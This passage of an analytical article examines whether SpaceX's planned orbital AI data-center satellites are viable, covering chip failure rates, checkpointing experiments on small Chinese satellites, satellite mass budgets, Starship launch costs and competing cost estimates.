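On average over the five years, 80 percent of the satellite's chips would be working. A fleet that SpaceX constantly renewed would therefore need about 25 percent more satellites than one in which nothing failed. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and everything else except the chips. This looks somewhat too pessimistic, because 38 percent is the share of chips lost by the end of the fifth year rather than the average over the five years.

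All of this assumes that each failure disables only one chip. Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades, so each holds four AI chips. A chip that fails by shorting its power supply could disable the other three. If every failure did this, a blade would have a 15 percent chance of lasting five years, because all four of its chips would have to last that long. On average, fewer than three of the 18 blades would still work, leaving about 11 working chips.

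A failure that blocked NVLink for all 72 chips would be worse still. If each chip has a 9 percent chance of failing in a year, the first chip on a satellite fails after 54 days on average. If that failure stopped the whole computer, a typical AI1 would stop working within two months.

| Yearly failure rate per chip | Chips left after five years, if each fails alone | Chips left, if each failure disables a blade | Average time to the first failure |
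|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (half of Meta's) | 57 | 29 | 110 days |
| 9% (Meta's) | 45 | 11 | 54 days |
| 18% (double) | 27 | 1 | 26 days |

Most real failures would probably disable a single chip, but some would disable a whole blade. Still, containing failures matters more than making them rarer. A satellite with half of Meta's failure rate ends up with fewer working chips than one with Meta's full rate if each failure disables a whole blade on the first and only one chip on the second.

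NVLink may tolerate failures fairly well. In the ground version of the NVL72, every AI chip connects to all nine switch trays, so losing one tray would cut bandwidth by about a ninth. Nvidia says that rack can keep running while a technician replaces a switch tray. The orbital version's midplane is a bigger worry because every blade depends on it.

### Spare chips and saved work

Software can work around dead chips because NVLink lets any chip exchange data with any other. If a model needs eight chips, it can use any eight working ones. A new satellite could run nine copies of such a model. Once only 45 chips still worked, it could run five copies and have five chips left over.

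When chips fail, the remaining ones can also use their share of the power and cooling. The ground version draws 227 kilowatts at its highest setting, and the August design of AI1 averages 175. If the orbital version draws as much as the ground version, the satellite could run all its remaining chips at the highest setting once about 55 were left. At Meta's failure rate, that would take a little under three years. The satellite's output would therefore fall more slowly than its number of chips.

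Spare AI chips make less sense. If the operator kept eight of the 72 in reserve, all eight would be in use after about 15 months. To have 72 working chips after five years, the satellite would have to start with about 115. It is usually better to use every chip from the first day, because a chip in reserve does no work while it becomes outdated.

Spares are more useful for cheap parts that everything else depends on, such as power converters. SpaceX has announced redundant pumping loops, and each satellite would also have redundant propulsion, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia has announced spare AI chips.

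Testing before launch could help a lot, because electronics often fail either early or late in their lives. SpaceX could run each computer at full load for several weeks, shake it as a rocket would, and run it again. Weak chips would then fail while somebody could still replace them. NVIDIA calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified" but has not published the tests behind the term, and qualifying a design is different from testing every unit. SpaceX could also check new satellites in a low orbit first, as it does with Starlink, so that air resistance soon brings down any that don't work.

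The other remedy is for a computer to save its intermediate results regularly, so that it can resume from the last saved point after a failure. At the rate per chip seen in Meta's 16,384 chips, ordinary faults would interrupt one AI1 about once a month. A thousand satellites training one model would be interrupted every 42 minutes. Radiation would probably interrupt them more often than that.

Training software already saves its progress this way. A chatbot has little to save, because another satellite can take over a conversation by reprocessing its text, which takes only a few seconds even for a long conversation. Nvidia promises recovery from bit flips, but neither it nor SpaceX has described how Starmind would move work off a failing satellite.

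### How overheating stopped AI jobs in orbit

The most detailed record of interrupted AI work in orbit comes from two small Chinese satellites, BUPT-1 and BUPT-2. BUPT-1, about the size of a large shoebox, flies in a sun-synchronous orbit at 490 kilometers. Li and colleagues put two Raspberry Pi 4B boards (cheap computers the size of a credit card) and two Atlas 200 DK accelerators (small AI computers from Huawei) on it. None had special protection against radiation. For about four months, the satellite recorded its power, battery charge and surface temperature every few seconds.

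Heat from the computers flowed into a shared aluminum surface, which the satellite had to keep below 30 °C. One accelerator at full load heated the surface to that limit in about nine hours. With two running, it took about 40 minutes. The operating system stopped the first job after 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after 110 minutes.

The same problem arose much faster when Li and colleagues ran a longer AI job using Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that processes images and video. The device warmed from 45 °C to its shutdown limit of 55 °C in 48 seconds, but answering a question about a video can take several minutes. Ordinary software lost all its progress at each shutdown and started again, so it might never finish.

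The team's answer was Rover, a program that saves the model's progress in a form suited to each stage of the work:

1. While the model processes the images, Rover saves the results at the boundaries between layers.
2. While the model reads the prompt, Rover saves the parts of the KV cache that are ready, along with the results needed to continue.
3. While the model writes, Rover saves several tokens' worth of new data at a time, because saving after every token would be slow.

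After a restart, Rover first loads whatever lets the model resume calculating soonest and fetches the rest in the meantime. In one recorded case, a request survived two shutdowns and finished in its third session. Rover completed most of its requests in orbit, while the ordinary software completed none. Saving the data increased energy use by 4 to 10 percent.

Unlike BUPT-1, AI1 would have pumped coolant and a large radiator, so it should not overheat in 48 seconds. The numbers therefore don't apply to AI1, though its thin cooling margin means its chips may also have to slow down or pause. Rover's method is also most useful on slow computers that can't finish a request between shutdowns. A Rubin would usually do better to restart the request.

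The battery results may be more relevant. BUPT-1 normally used about 16 percent of its battery's capacity between charges, but several days of continuous computing raised this to 35 percent, above the design limit of 30. Li and colleagues estimate that going from 25 to 30 percent shortens the battery's life by about a quarter. At the August design's average of 175 kilowatts, an AI1 that kept computing through 20 minutes of darkness would use about 58 kilowatt-hours. To stay within 30 percent, it would need a battery of almost 200 kilowatt-hours, weighing perhaps a ton, about half the weight of the whole satellite in the June design. AI1 could discharge its battery more deeply, because it would pass through darkness during only part of the year, but the battery is another part that wears out and nobody can replace.

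Software is the one thing operators can still repair. Sending a complete new image-recognition program to the BUPT-2 satellite would have taken 10.7 hours of radio contact, spread over about two weeks. A system called SateLight sent only the changes, which took seconds for a modest update. If the new version failed, SateLight restored the old one in about 36 seconds. Starlink's lasers could deliver the whole program to an AI1 satellite in a tenth of a second. The harder problem for Starmind would be to avoid sending a faulty update to thousands of satellites at once.

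### Do chips last as long in orbit as on Earth?

Engadget reports that Starcloud thinks orbital data centers could last as long as those on the ground. It also cites Google's finding that its Trillium hardware could probably work in orbit for five years. That finding is good evidence about radiation damage, but the short test did not cover years of heat, worn power supplies or cracked solder.

Starcloud's satellite carries only one H100, which is too few to show whether chips fail more often in orbit. A single chip has a 90 percent chance of surviving the 13 months since launch at Meta's failure rate, and an 81 percent chance at double that rate.

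Li and colleagues saw no radiation errors during months of operation, while overheating stopped jobs twice. They conclude that in low orbit, heat and energy become a problem before radiation does. This conclusion is fair for their satellite, but its four small boards have far fewer transistors than 72 Rubin GPUs, and some errors would have gone unnoticed.

Failures could also be rarer in orbit. Forethought mentions the absence of dust and humidity, and steadier temperatures once the satellite has survived launch. The best evidence comes from a sealed container of 864 servers that Microsoft sank to the seabed off the Orkney Islands in 2018 and left there for two years. The servers failed at one eighth of the rate of similar ones on land, and Microsoft suspected that the main reasons were the dry nitrogen inside and the lack of people bumping into things. If AI1 improved on Meta's rate by as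 much, 68 of its 72 chips would still work after five years.

AI1 would be harsher on servers than the bottom of the North Sea, though. The sea kept Microsoft's servers cool, while Rubins cooled with 60 °C liquid would run near their temperature limit and wear out faster. Launch vibration can also start cracks that take months to spread. Because some effects would make chips fail more often and others less often, even the claim that orbit is worse for chips than the ground is a guess.

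The first few AI1 satellites would provide much better evidence of the failure rate. Each should lose six or seven chips in its first year at Meta's rate and 13 at double that rate, so a handful would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

### Replacing the whole satellite

SpaceX seems to plan to handle wear and failure by building more satellites, not by maintaining those in orbit. The company promised "minimal ongoing operational or maintenance needs" in its FCC application, as quoted in *SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit* (Zlatev, 2026). On its web page, SpaceX advertises a modular design that accepts computers from any chip supplier, which makes upgrades easier in the factory but doesn't help a satellite already in orbit.

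Since 2020, robotic vehicles built by the American company Northrop Grumman have docked with two communications satellites that were running low on fuel and taken over their steering. The vehicles didn't replace any parts, and the satellites were large and expensive. Sending a robot to each AI1 satellite to change a few chips would be hard to justify when SpaceX plans to build thousands of new satellites.

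Neither SpaceX's AI1 page nor Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy announcement gives a service life. Forethought assumes five years because that is how long Starlink satellites last. Operators on the ground also replace AI chips after roughly five years, but they keep the building, power supply and cooling, which Forethought expects to last 20 years. An orbital operator loses the satellite's structure, power supply and cooling along with the chips.

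According to *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*, a five-year life would mean retiring about 200,000 of a million satellites each year, or almost 550 a day. SpaceX would have to launch as many to keep the constellation at full size. At 175 kilowatts each, the replacements would carry 35 gigawatts of computing a year. To reach its goal of 100 gigawatts a year, the company would probably need to make the satellites about three times as powerful or get permission for more of them. Replacement on this scale also depends on Starship. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors, says that AI satellites at scale need a fully reusable Starship to make economic sense.

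SpaceX would have to dispose of about 200,000 old satellites a year. About 40,000 would burn up in the atmosphere, and SpaceX would move some or all of the rest to more distant disposal orbits. It expects more than 99 percent of disposals to succeed, Converge Digest reports. Even a 1 percent failure rate would strand about 2,000 satellites a year.

A satellite can dispose of itself without working AI chips, but it needs its thrusters, controls and radio. SpaceX therefore has a reason to retire some satellites early, before those parts fail, even if many of the chips are still running.

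## How much do the remedies add to the cost?

Unlike a data center on the ground, an AI1 has to carry its own solar array and radiator, and SpaceX has to pay to launch them. Most critics who have worked through the engineering say this makes orbital computing expensive but not impossible.

### Does AI1 fit in two tons?

SpaceX has not published a breakdown of AI1's mass, only a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton. At the June peak of 150 kilowatts, AI1 would weigh 2.1 tons. Nvidia's orbital computer weighs about half a ton, which leaves 1.6 tons for everything else.

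The part weights in the table are estimates, mostly based on ranges that Turyshev gives for a 100-kilowatt computing satellite. The light version uses the lightest plausible value for each part, with Forethought's panel weights for the radiator. Its chips idle in the Earth's shadow, so the batteries only have to keep the coolant from freezing. The middle version uses more typical values and can keep computing through 20 minutes of darkness.

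| Part | Light version | Middle version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Solar array, 150 kW | 910 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Radiator, 110 m² | 260 kg | 550 kg |
| Batteries | 25 kg | 310 kg |
| Structure, steering, electronics, propulsion, lasers | 335 kg | 910 kg |
| Radiation shielding | Within the computer's 500 kg | 110 kg |
| **Total** | **2,030 kg** | **3,880 kg** |

The light version fits with about 100 kilograms to spare. The middle version weighs nearly twice as much as the satellite SpaceX describes, and it would be too heavy even without a solar array. If SpaceX's ratio refers to average power instead of peak power, AI1 weighs only 1.7 tons, and the light version is also too heavy.

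The solar array matters most because it is the heaviest part. The light version assumes 165 watts per kilogram, the top of the range in Turyshev's survey figures for spacecraft. Turyshev's examples use 100. SpaceX has built arrays for more than 10,000 satellites and may well do better than the survey figures, but it hasn't said what its arrays weigh.

Estimates of the radiator's mass differ partly because people count its area differently. Varma, in *Musk’s Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore’s Law Stays Slow*, assumes 5 kilograms per square meter of panel, which gives AI1 a radiator of 550 kilograms. Turyshev assumes 5 kilograms per square meter of radiating surface, which gives 1,100 kilograms because AI1's panel radiates from both faces. Varma's method seems better for AI1, since a panel doesn't get heavier because its back also radiates.

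This also helps explain why the whole of AI1 would weigh about 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average power, less than Turyshev's "physics floor" of 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt for the array and radiator alone. That floor depends on the weights Turyshev assumed for arrays and radiators, so it isn't a physical limit.

With the larger array and radiator reported in August, the light version would weigh 2.5 tons. If SpaceX kept its ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton, a satellite with the July peak of 250 kilowatts would weigh 3.6 tons. The costs below use the June figures, the only ones for which SpaceX has published a ratio.

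### What a Starship flight costs

SpaceX charges customers about $1,500 per kilogram to reach low orbit on Falcon Heavy, according to Engadget, and about $3,000 on Falcon 9, according to the consultancy Altman Solon. AI1 is too big for Falcon 9, and Starmind's economics depend on SpaceX's own cost per Starship flight.

The added cost depends mainly on how many times SpaceX can fly each rocket. Starship has two stages, a booster and an upper stage called the ship, and Forethought assumes that building both costs $90 million. If SpaceX threw both away after one flight, launching would cost about $475 per kilogram. If each booster flew ten times but each ship only once, the cost would fall to $228. It would fall to $93 if both flew ten times, and to $51 if both flew 25 times.

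Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). SpaceX cut that mission short because an engine shut down early during the ascent. On the next flight, launched on November 13, the ship made 14 orbits, and the launch tower caught it with its mechanical arms the following day, the first catch of a ship returning from orbit. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but its engines stopped too soon, and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

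No Starship upper stage has yet flown twice. SpaceX has caught one, but Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, points out that the catch didn't prove the ship could fly again, since SpaceX still had to inspect its heat shield and engines. A week later, Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*, reported that Musk plans to retire the ship and put it on display.

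By weight alone, a reusable Starship carrying 150 tons could take about 70 AI1 satellites of 2.1 tons, or about 40 of 3.6 tons. The real number could be lower. A rocket bound for a near-polar orbit gets no help from the Earth's rotation, so it can carry less, and SpaceX hasn't said how much room a folded AI1 takes up. The two Starships that reached orbit each released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. At Forethought's figure of $95 million for a single-use rocket, launching 26 satellites costs $3.7 million each.

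### From $1,500 to $50 per kilogram

Google treats $200 per kilogram as the launch price at which orbital data centers become worth considering. According to TechTarget, its researchers calculated that orbital power costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at today's launch prices, compared with $570 to $3,000 for a data center in the United States. At $200 per kilogram, orbital power would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year.

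This comparison makes orbit look cheaper than it is because it seems to leave out the cost of building the satellite. Over five years, $810 a year comes to about $4,000, which at $200 per kilogram is just enough to launch 20 kilograms. That is a realistic satellite weight per kilowatt, so launch uses up the whole amount. Harper (2026), in *The $200/kg Threshold*, sensibly treats $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch cost alone no longer decides whether orbit can compete.

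Bain sets a stricter threshold in its July brief, which says launches must cost $50 to $100 per kilogram for orbital data centers to be economical, according to Engadget. Forethought puts overall parity at around $100 per kilogram. Its $250 threshold applies only to solar power in orbit compared with off-grid solar power on the ground.

The next table applies these prices to one AI1. Forethought assumes that computers, including their chips, cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.1 million for 120 kilowatts. The last column shows how much SpaceX could then spend on building the satellite, without its computer, and still match the cost of a data center on the ground. It uses an estimate by Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at the startup Varda Space Industries, that a gigawatt on the ground costs $15.9 billion over five years, or $1.9 million for AI1's share. Because SpaceX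 can't replace failed chips, it would need about 25 percent more satellites, so each one can cost only $1.5 million to build and launch.

| Launch price per kg | Launching one AI1 | Compared with its computer | Left for building the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (Falcon Heavy) | $3.2 million | 105% | Nothing |
| $475 (Starship used once) | $1.0 million | 33% | $0.5 million |
| $200 (Google's threshold) | $430,000 | 14% | $1.1 million |
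| $100 (top of Bain's range) | $210,000 | 7% | $1.3 million |
| $50 (bottom of Bain's range) | $110,000 | 3.5% | $1.4 million |

At today's Falcon Heavy price, launching the satellite would cost about as much as its computer, and orbit could not compete even if SpaceX built the rest of the satellite for free. Lowering the launch price from $1,500 to $200 a kilogram would save a lot at every step, but going from $200 to $50 would save only about $320,000 more per satellite. SpaceX might save as much by making a cheaper solar array.

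A budget of $1.3 million is tight for a spacecraft. It comes to about $800 per kilogram of array, radiator, lasers and thrusters, including assembly and testing. SpaceX has not said what an AI1 costs to build.

### What each remedy costs

Launching the extra weight of the remedies is expensive today but would be cheap at the prices SpaceX hopes for. The table uses the middle version's weights and counts the extra satellites as a quarter of a 2.1-ton AI1.

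| Remedy | Extra mass per AI1 | Launch at $1,500 per kg | Launch at $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator | 550 kg | $825,000 | $55,000 |
| 10 mm of aluminum around the computer | 110 kg | $165,000 | $11,000 |
| Batteries for 20 minutes of darkness | 310 kg | $465,000 | $31,000 |
| 25% more satellites, to make up for failed chips | 535 kg | $800,000 | $54,000 |

SpaceX also has to build the radiator. Forethought expects thermal hardware to make up 2 to 5 percent of the total cost of an orbital data center, or roughly $80,000 to $260,000 for an AI1. By Forethought's figures, cooling the same computer on the ground would cost about $360,000. So Musk may be right that cooling is cheaper in space, if SpaceX can make panels as light as Forethought assumes. With radiators as heavy as the space station's and launches at $250 per kilogram, the cost would rise by more than $8 billion per gigawatt,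 or almost $1 million per AI1.

Thermal hardware is 7 to 10 percent of the cost excluding the chips. Including the chips lowers its share to 2 to 5 percent.

Radiation would add more to the cost through lost work than through shielding. To make up for stopping all work in the South Atlantic Anomaly, SpaceX would need about 5 percent more satellites, including their computers. At $4.6 million for a complete AI1 in orbit, that adds $230,000 per satellite, about 20 times the cost of launching the aluminum shielding. It would therefore make sense to spend more on software that lets the chips keep working safely.

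The lack of repairs is the most expensive problem. If each AI1 costs $1.5 million to build and launch without its computer, 25 percent more satellites add almost $400,000 for each one originally planned. Forethought's allowance of 38 percent would add $570,000. Turyshev gets a similar result by calculating the cost of each year of computing a satellite delivers. Over a five-year mission, that cost rises by 27 percent if the satellite has a 10 percent yearly risk of failing completely, and by 58 percent if the risk is 20 percent.

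When Turyshev also accounts for obsolescence, by assuming that the best computers on the ground become 20 percent more efficient each year, the penalty at a 10 percent failure risk rises from 27 to 93 percent. But chips on the ground become outdated just as fast, so orbit adds only the loss of the hardware around the chips and any delay between making the chips and launching them.

### Why the cost models disagree

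McCalip's interactive calculator compares the costs of orbital and ground data centers. TechTarget reports that, as of July 20, it estimated the cost of a gigawatt of capacity in orbit at $51.1 billion over five years, more than three times the cost on the ground. In Forethought's middle scenario, orbit is slightly cheaper than the ground.

McCalip's $15.9 billion for the ground is less than Forethought assumes for the chips alone, so the calculator must leave the chips out. The table also removes them from Forethought's totals to make the estimates comparable.

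| Estimate for 1 GW over five years, without chips | Launch price per kg | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCalip, July 2026 | Probably about $1,500 | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | $22.6 billion | $11.2 to $16.9 billion |
| Forethought, median | $100 | $9.4 billion | $11.2 to $16.9 billion |
| Forethought, bullish | $50 | $4.7 billion | $11.2 to $16.9 billion |

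McCalip and Forethought roughly agree on the cost of a data center on the ground, so nearly all of their disagreement is about the cost in orbit. Most of that difference comes from launch prices. Shelbi's *Orbital Compute* puts the mass of McCalip's one-gigawatt orbital data center at about 22 million kilograms, a figure apparently taken from an earlier version of the calculator. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $33 billion, leaving $18 billion of McCalip's total for the satellites. At $250 per kilogram, the total would fall to about $24 billion, close to Forethought's $22.6 billion.

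The agreement is partly coincidental. In one Forethought scenario, about 1,100 Starship launches put 4 gigawatts in orbit, which implies roughly 40 kilograms per kilowatt, almost twice McCalip's figure. Forethought's satellites are therefore heavier per kilowatt but much cheaper to build.

This matters more as launches get cheaper. At $100 per kilogram, McCalip's satellites would still cost about $20 billion per gigawatt to build and launch, more than the data center on the ground. Forethought's estimate is less than half that. So the launch price decides the comparison until it falls to a few hundred dollars per kilogram, and then the cost of building the satellite does. *Crunching the numbers* also lists satellite cost per watt among the main unknowns, with the weight of panels and radiators and the effect of radiation on the chips.

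Turyshev calculates how much an operator could afford to spend, rather than forecasting a total. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and the facility it replaces would cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram combined. At AI1's advertised weight, the limit rises to between $560 and $2,200. Turyshev's result is pessimistic largely because the assumed weight is about twice what SpaceX says it can achieve.

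The limit is too strict because it leaves out the cost of electricity on the ground, which is the main saving from moving to orbit. It is also too generous, because it compares the full cost of a satellite with that of a building that may last four times as long, without adjusting for the difference in lifetime.

Consultants mostly publish ratios, which are harder to compare. Bain estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than a ground facility today, while BCG estimates 2.5 to 3 times as much. These estimates may be closer than they look, because adding the same chip cost to the orbital and ground totals lowers the ratio between them. Without chips, McCalip's orbital data center costs 3.2 times as much as the one on the ground. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to each reduces that to about 1.8 times.

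More expensive chips make the extra cost of orbit a smaller percentage of the total, but they don't reduce it. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost before computers at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground. It then argues that ground costs are approaching those of orbit, because Nvidia's next large systems may cost $100 per watt. Most of that $100 must be for the computers, which SpaceX would also have to buy, and this weakens the argument for orbit.

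### Musk's two or three years

In early 2026 Musk predicted that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two years, or maybe three, which would be early 2029 at the latest. His reasoning depends on cheap launches. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) quotes a more careful version, that putting AI in space makes sense "as soon as the cost to orbit drops to a low number".

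Forethought's timeline is close to Musk's. In May it estimated that orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years (2029 to 2031) if Starship's development stayed on track. Bain thinks the economics could begin to favor orbit by the mid-2030s, and Google's researchers consider a launch price of $200 per kilogram plausible at about the same time. BCG expects orbit to still be about 1.5 times as expensive as the ground after a decade, but it also expects satellites to win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 through work such as processing data that is not allowed to cross national borders.

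The main reason to doubt Musk's date is how long reuse may take to achieve. A launch price near $100 per kilogram requires boosters and ships that each fly about ten times, with little repair between flights. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and first flew one for the tenth time in May 2021. If Starship took as long, counting from the catch in November, a ship would make its tenth flight in 2032. Starship could get there sooner, because SpaceX now has far more experience and designed it for quick reuse. But a ship returning from orbit is much faster and hotter than a returning Falcon booster, and SpaceX has never reused an upper stage.

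Even with cheap launches, SpaceX would need to know how long its satellites last. Satellites launched in late 2027 would have spent little more than a year in orbit by early 2029.

Cost may not decide when SpaceX builds Starmind. Patrick Bowen, chief executive of the chip startup Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX needs to deploy faster than data centers on the ground but doesn't need to be cheaper. Connecting a data center to the grid can take up to five years in parts of the United States. Forethought adds that SpaceX could accept early losses to secure the market while no competitor has a rocket like Starship.

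But SpaceX, at least, can currently also add capacity faster on the ground. Its AI lab, xAI, brought a data center in Memphis online in 122 days by generating power on site, and Griessel reports that the company wants 5 to 10 gigawatts of capacity on the ground by 2027. When Forethought wrote in May, federal approvals limited Starship to 145 launches a year. With 70 AI1 satellites on each flight, SpaceX could add about 1.2 gigawatts a year in orbit.
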